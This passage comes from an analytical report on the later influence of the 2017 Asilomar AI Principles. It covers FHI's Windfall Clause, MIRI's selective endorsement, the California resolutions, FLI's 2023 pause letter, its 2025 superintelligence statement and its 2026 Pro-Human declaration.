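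Dafoe's discussion of international cooperation helps to explain why the principles might earn only a footnote. He thought that such cooperation often begins with norms, moves on to weak treaties between a few countries, and becomes firmer when countries set up institutions. The Asilomar principles belong to the first stage. Dafoe was more interested in the later ones, and he described four possible international bodies of increasing strength:

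- an agency that sets safety standards
- one that also checks compliance and authorises sanctions
- one that can enforce cooperation itself
- one that controls the development of advanced AI directly

The Windfall Clause was FHI's most concrete attempt to turn a general promise into an obligation. A company would commit, well before it made any enormous profits from AI, to sharing them. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, cited the Asilomar principles once, among five sources, to support the statement that influential developers, officials and industry groups had "declared their intent to develop AI ethically". They complained that few people had proposed ways to turn such declarations into legal commitments.

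They suggested a scale that works like income tax and depends on a company's profits as a share of the world's total economic output:

| Part of profits, as a share of world output | Share the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the paper's example, a company makes $5 trillion in a year when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2,412 billion ($24.12 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion), for a total of $488.12 billion. A company could follow this rule and a court could enforce it, unlike principle 23's requirement that superintelligence benefit all of humanity.

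The clause resembles principle 23, and also principle 15, which calls for broad sharing of the prosperity that AI creates. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a longer report on the proposal, traces it instead to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which it cites for the phrase "common good". The report cites the Asilomar principles in an endnote, with more than twenty other works on the need for AI to benefit humanity. FLI had helped to fund the report, and Aguirre had commented on it, so ignorance of the principles is not a plausible explanation for the choice of source.

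In the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, the interviewer, Lucas Perry, introduced FHI's windfall clause as an attempt to serve the common good principle in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had also proposed a windfall clause in that book, so principle 23 and FHI's proposal are best understood as derived separately from the same passage.

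Bostrom's main paper on policy for superintelligence, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018), does not mention the Asilomar principles. It also handles disagreement about values differently. FLI had looked for statements that nearly everyone could accept, whereas Bostrom and colleagues asked how the arrival of superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever those priorities were to begin with. If someone gives economic equality a weight of *X* today, the question is what weight, *f*(*X*), they should give it in a world with superintelligence. People can disagree about *X* and still agree that *f*(*X*) should be higher than *X*.

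Extreme wealth is one reason it might be. If a country became so rich that 0.1% of its income could give everyone in the world an excellent life, even people who care only slightly about foreigners should want it to give that much. The difference between giving nothing and giving 0.1% would then matter more than the difference between giving 0.1% and giving 10%.

One of the paper's aims, "universal benefit", is similar to principle 23 but adds an argument for it. Bostrom and colleagues argued that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk from superintelligence, so fairness requires that she also receive some of the benefit. They also went beyond the Asilomar list, for example by asking governments to prevent the mistreatment of digital minds that might be able to suffer.

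It is also in some tension with principle 4. In a footnote, Bostrom and colleagues wrote that AI research might need different norms from most basic research, where scientists prize openness, and that researchers might also have to consider the strategic effects of their findings. Bostrom had said something similar at Asilomar.

The paper does not cite the Asilomar principles. Its first version dates from 2016, before the conference, but Bostrom and colleagues kept revising it. The 2018 version refers to that year's House of Lords report, so they had time to add the principles and evidently did not need them.

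Oxford had a stronger incentive to mention the principles. For the UK's 2021 national research assessment, which influenced their funding, universities submitted case studies showing how their work had affected the outside world. The University of Oxford's *AI*, the case study on FHI, covers effects from 2014 to 2020 but mentions neither the Asilomar principles nor the conference. It lists sales of more than 250,000 copies of *Superintelligence*, evidence to parliamentary committees, work with DeepMind and OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy's decision to fund AI safety. It also describes the Windfall Clause as an extension of an idea from Bostrom's book.

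The principles had thousands of signatures and a line that closely follows Bostrom, so they would have been attractive evidence for the case study. It had only about 750 words for the effects and room for ten supporting sources, and Oxford may have found FHI's contribution hard to prove. Even so, Oxford evidently thought it had better examples of FHI's influence.

### CHAI and MIRI

CHAI's clearest link to the principles is still Russell's signature. Russell presented the centre's programme to general readers in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), but that programme is older than principle 10, so it cannot by itself show that CHAI was applying the principles. It is an open question whether Russell or his colleagues used them in later research.

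MIRI publicised the principles more selectively than CSER did. Its February 2017 newsletter said that its staff had signed, and mentioned only the cautions about arms races, value misalignment, recursive self-improvement and superintelligent AI. Recursive self-improvement means an AI system making itself more capable, then using its new abilities to do so again. The selection closely matches MIRI's own concerns and omits the principles on privacy, courts and shared prosperity. MIRI endorsed the whole list, but apparently valued it mainly for drawing attention to dangers it had been warning about for years.

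In 2018 MIRI decided to keep much of its research private. On a plain reading, this conflicts with principle 4, which both Soares and Yudkowsky had signed, because other researchers cannot examine or build on work they never see. MIRI could reasonably reply that a group should withhold findings it expects to help others build dangerous systems, and that principle 21 requires planning and mitigation in proportion to the risks. But principle 4 has no exception for dangerous knowledge, and the list has no rule for which principle takes priority, so both MIRI and its critics could cite the principles in their favour.

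## What open letters, testimony and legislation show

FLI made far more public use of the principles than the other five organisations did. It promoted them to researchers and legislators, and in 2023 it used one of them to argue for a pause in AI development. Its later appeals for a ban on superintelligence do not mention the principles.

### The discussion series and *Life 3.0*

In February 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) began a weekly series of articles on individual principles. It announced the series in its *FLI February, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), where it invited public comment and quoted the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who called the principles "a work in progress". The series' index page, *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, lists 14 articles and 15 interviews. None of the eleven leaders gave an interview, although Anca Dragan of CHAI did. Judging by their titles,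 13 of the articles each cover one principle, leaving ten principles without an article, including numbers 22 (self-improving systems) and 23 (superintelligence).

The sharpest disagreement was over principle 19, on not assuming limits to AI's capabilities. Dan Weld, who signed the principles with reservations about this one, told the Future of Life Institute that he worried much more about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill than about a system deciding to kill by itself. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who also signed, compared AI safety to cryptography, where researchers assume the worst case by default. He argued that if people prepare for extremely capable AI and it never arrives, they will still be in a very good position.

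That argument works only if the preparation requires few resources. Weld objected that it uses up attention needed for other problems. Principle 19 rules out a strong assumption about AI's limits but gives no guidance on how to divide effort between present and future dangers, so it does not resolve the disagreement.

The public commented too late to affect the text. The California legislature reprinted the principles in 2018, and a second California resolution repeated them in the same wording in 2023.

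Tegmark also reprinted the principles in the epilogue of *Life 3.0* (2017), his popular book on the future of AI. The epilogue tells the story of FLI, including the Asilomar conference. Tegmark was an organiser describing his own project, so his account is better evidence of how FLI wanted people to see the principles than of their influence.

### Resolutions in California

In April 2018 California Assembly member Kevin Kiley introduced resolution ACR 215. The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the text of that resolution, reprints all 23 principles and "expresses its support" for them as guiding values for AI development and related public policy. Five years later another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, introduced a nearly identical resolution, ACR 96. The table is based on the legislative histories in Open States' *ACR 215* (2018) and *ACR 96* (2023).

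| | ACR 215 | ACR 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 5 April 2018, by Kiley | 12 June 2023, by Hoover |
| Sponsors | 73 | 70 |
| Assembly | Adopted on 25 June 2018 | Adopted 74–0 on 14 August 2023 |
| Senate | Adopted 39–0 on 30 August 2018 | Sent to the Judiciary Committee on 23 August 2023; no vote recorded |
| Legal duties for AI developers | None | None |

A concurrent resolution records the opinion of both houses and does not make law. ACR 215 instructs only the Assembly's chief clerk, who was to send copies to Kiley. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) called the vote "historic" in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) and described the resolution as legislation, but conceded that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". Aguirre thanked Kiley for leading the effort, and FLI encouraged other governments to follow.

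Kiley supported the principles partly for commercial reasons. He said endorsing them would help "reinforce California's competitive edge" in AI and spread the benefits. In the same announcement, FLI's policy lead, Jessica Cussins, hoped that new norms would counteract "dangerous race dynamics". The two aims are compatible if safer products sell better, but they conflict when safety work delays a product. Under Principle 5, developers should cooperate in such cases, but the resolution gave them no new reason to do so.

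FLI also took its case to other states. Aguirre testified to Vermont legislators in April 2021, though testimony is not binding.

ACR 96, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), had 52 Democratic and 18 Republican sponsors. But the session ended in 2024 without a recorded Senate vote, so the resolution seems to have lapsed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), a staff analysis prepared before the Assembly's vote, lists no registered supporters or opponents. Even FLI had not registered its support, less than four months after its pause letter had made it widely known.

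The analysis also shows how loosely people can read the principles. The committee said the principles put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits and encourage uses of AI that benefit the environment, but none of the 23 mentions profits or the environment. The committee also thought the resolution did not specifically address the threat of human extinction, which AI researchers and company heads had warned about that May. But principle 21 explicitly covers "catastrophic or existential risks".

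### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published its best-known appeal, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems that compete with human intelligence can pose profound risks to society.
2. Principle 20, which the letter quotes, holds that people should plan for and manage advanced AI with care and resources to match its importance.
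3. This is not happening. AI companies are in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators cannot understand, predict or reliably control.
4. Developers should build powerful systems only when they have good reason to be confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. The greater a system's potential effects, the more confidence they need.
5. All AI labs should therefore stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If they do not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium.

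During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would check that developers followed them. FLI also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, and legal liability for harm caused by AI. It stressed that AI development in general could continue. Russell, who signed, later complained in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About* that some people had misread the letter as a ban on AI research.

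Principle 20 supports only the second step. A company could accept it and still reject the pause by arguing that its planning was already adequate or that six months would be too short to help. The principle doesn't specify how much care is enough, so the disagreement is about steps 3 and 4. FLI used the principle mainly to show that the field had already accepted a standard, and then accused the field of falling short of it. This was a reasonable use of a widely endorsed list, and it shows that even a vague principle can be useful for criticising the people who signed it.

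FLI's new standard was far stricter than the old one. The protocols were supposed to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", whereas principle 6 calls for verifiable safety only "where applicable and feasible". As legal precedent for the stricter standard, FLI cited the OECD's AI principles instead of its own, which was sensible because governments had adopted the OECD's.

The companies did not pause. The Guardian (2023) reported six months later that Tegmark had never expected the letter to stop them. He blamed a "race to the bottom" in which no company could stop alone, which is the problem principle 5 was supposed to prevent.

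### From a pause to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute released its next major appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It does not cite the Asilomar principles, though it covers the same subject as principle 23.

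Principle 23 and the 2025 statement differ mainly in their conditions. Principle 23 concerns only the purpose of superintelligence, so a company could claim to comply by declaring good intentions. Under the 2025 statement, a company would have to wait until scientists agreed that its plans were safe and the public accepted them, whatever its intentions.

Neither text says who would judge whether its conditions had been met. If 70% of AI researchers thought superintelligence could be built safely and 55% of the public wanted it, the 2025 statement does not make clear whether the prohibition should end. FLI used a more exact test in 2017, when it required 90% support for each principle, though only from its own guests.

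In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a later-dated version of FLI's launch announcement, Hardin (2026) quoted Russell as describing the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but as a requirement for adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the first condition, but the second could keep the prohibition in place even after every scientist was satisfied.

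FLI also somewhat overstated the public's support. Tegmark said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. In the poll FLI released with the statement, 5% supported the existing lack of regulation, and 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. The 95% therefore seems to include everyone who did not choose the status quo, even people with no firm view. The 64%, still a clear majority, is much better evidence of support for FLI's proposal.

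*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* grew out of a meeting in New Orleans on 26–28 January 2026 (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The public version has 33 short principles in five groups. It does not mention Asilomar, but several passages closely match the 2017 principles.

| Subject | Asilomar principles, 2017 | Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" (16) | The same words |
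| Failure transparency | If a system causes harm, people should be able to find out why (7) | The same, and also who is responsible |
| Shared prosperity | Broad sharing of the prosperity that AI creates (15) | Nearly the same words |
| Self-improvement | "Strict safety and control measures" (22) | A ban on designs that can improve themselves autonomously |
| Superintelligence | Only for shared ideals and everyone's benefit (23) | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public support |

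The matches in the first three rows are too close to be a coincidence, particularly since two of the principles kept their 2017 titles. FLI was still drawing on the Asilomar text nine years later, but it no longer relied on the name. On the subjects in the last two rows, it had moved from asking developers for caution to asking for prohibitions.

The declaration also goes further on enforcement, calling for legal liability for developers and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. These demands still need legislation to take effect, but unlike most of the 2017 principles, they are specific enough for a legislator to turn into a bill.

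### Which leaders signed

The 2023 column below is based on the letter's list of prominent signatories, which includes only some of the more than 27,000 names. The 2026 column is based on the declaration's public list of endorsers as of May 2026.

| Leader in January 2017 | Pause letter, 2023 | Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Pro-Human declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Yes | Yes | Yes |
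| Max Tegmark | Yes | Promoted it; signature not confirmed | Yes |
| Anthony Aguirre | Yes | Promoted it; signature not confirmed | Yes |
| Jaan Tallinn | Yes | Not confirmed | Yes |
| Nate Soares | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Huw Price | Yes | Not confirmed | Not listed |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Yes | Not confirmed | Not listed |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | No | Not confirmed | Not listed |
| Nick Bostrom | Not in the sample | Not confirmed | Not listed |
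| Martin Rees | Not in the sample | Not confirmed | Not listed |
| Stephen Cave | Not in the sample | Not confirmed | Not listed |

The evidence for Soares in 2025 is the blogger thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, which includes Soares among the signatories who had commented. Soares would have written a different statement but did not want small differences to get in the way.

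Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that he did not sign the 2023 letter because it asked for too little. A missing signature therefore does not necessarily mean that someone was indifferent or opposed to slowing AI down.

Of the leaders known to have signed the pause letter, only Ó hÉigeartaigh was missing from the displayed signatories of the principles. MIRI still had a representative among the endorsers in 2026, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon.

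### Self-regulation and the case for influence

Blue and Hogan, writing in the *Journal of Digital Social Research*, argue that the Asilomar model favours self-regulation by scientists and industry and leaves regulators and the public to react. They point out that the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA, usually treated as a success, helped biologists avoid strict government regulation. Scientists, ethicists and lawyers who met at Asilomar in 2000 to review the 1975 meeting's legacy concluded that the original model was no longer suitable, partly because commercial interests in genetics had become so strong.

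Paul Berg, who led the 1975 meeting, thought that such self-governance depended on scientists at publicly funded institutions acting early, before companies dominated the research. Blue and Hogan argue that AI does not meet this condition. The biologists also stopped their experiments before they met to write the rules, whereas FLI published principles in 2017 and asked for a pause only in 2023, when several companies were already competing to build the largest AI systems.

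This criticism applies more strongly to the 2017 meeting than to the pause letter. Blue and Hogan think the letter assumes that industry will remain in charge of ethics and regulation. The letter does give labs a part in writing the safety protocols, but it also says that "unelected tech leaders" must not make the most important decisions. It calls for independent audits, new regulators and, if necessary, a government moratorium, demands that a company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to make.

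By 2026 FLI had moved closer to its critics. According to Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the organisers deliberately left out leading industry figures such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and invited unions, religious groups and civil-society organisations. The declaration rejects "industry self-regulation" as oversight for AI systems that might be hard to control. It also extends people's rights to training data and to inferences about them, which addresses Blue and Hogan's objection that principle 12 covers only the data people generate, not the data others collect about them. Meredith Whittaker, one of the critics whose absence from FLI's earlier efforts Blue and Hogan had noted, endorsed the declaration. But FLI still chose whom to invite, so the public's part in the drafting remained limited.

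FLI bases its case for the principles' influence largely on how many people endorsed them. In 2018 it called them the most widely adopted effort of their kind, and it has since described them as one of the most influential sets of governance principles. Blue and Hogan partly agree, crediting the list with setting the agenda for later statements of principles. This is plausible, though later lists could also have resembled it because both drew on the same earlier reports.

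The California record gives FLI's claim only modest support. Legislators knew about the principles, and the 2023 committee thought using them in policy decisions could help protect Californians. The same analysis lists four other AI bills from that year but doesn't trace any to the principles. One would have created a state office for AI, and another would have set rules for automated decision tools. Both had stalled in the appropriations committees, which review what bills would cost. The Asilomar resolutions probably won unanimous support largely because they cost almost nothing and imposed no duties on anyone.

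The record also does not show that the principles prevented regulation. The committee presented them as a guide for future AI policy, not as a reason to avoid regulating companies, and no company had registered its support for ACR 96. The industry made no visible effort in Sacramento in 2023 to use the principles to avoid binding rules.
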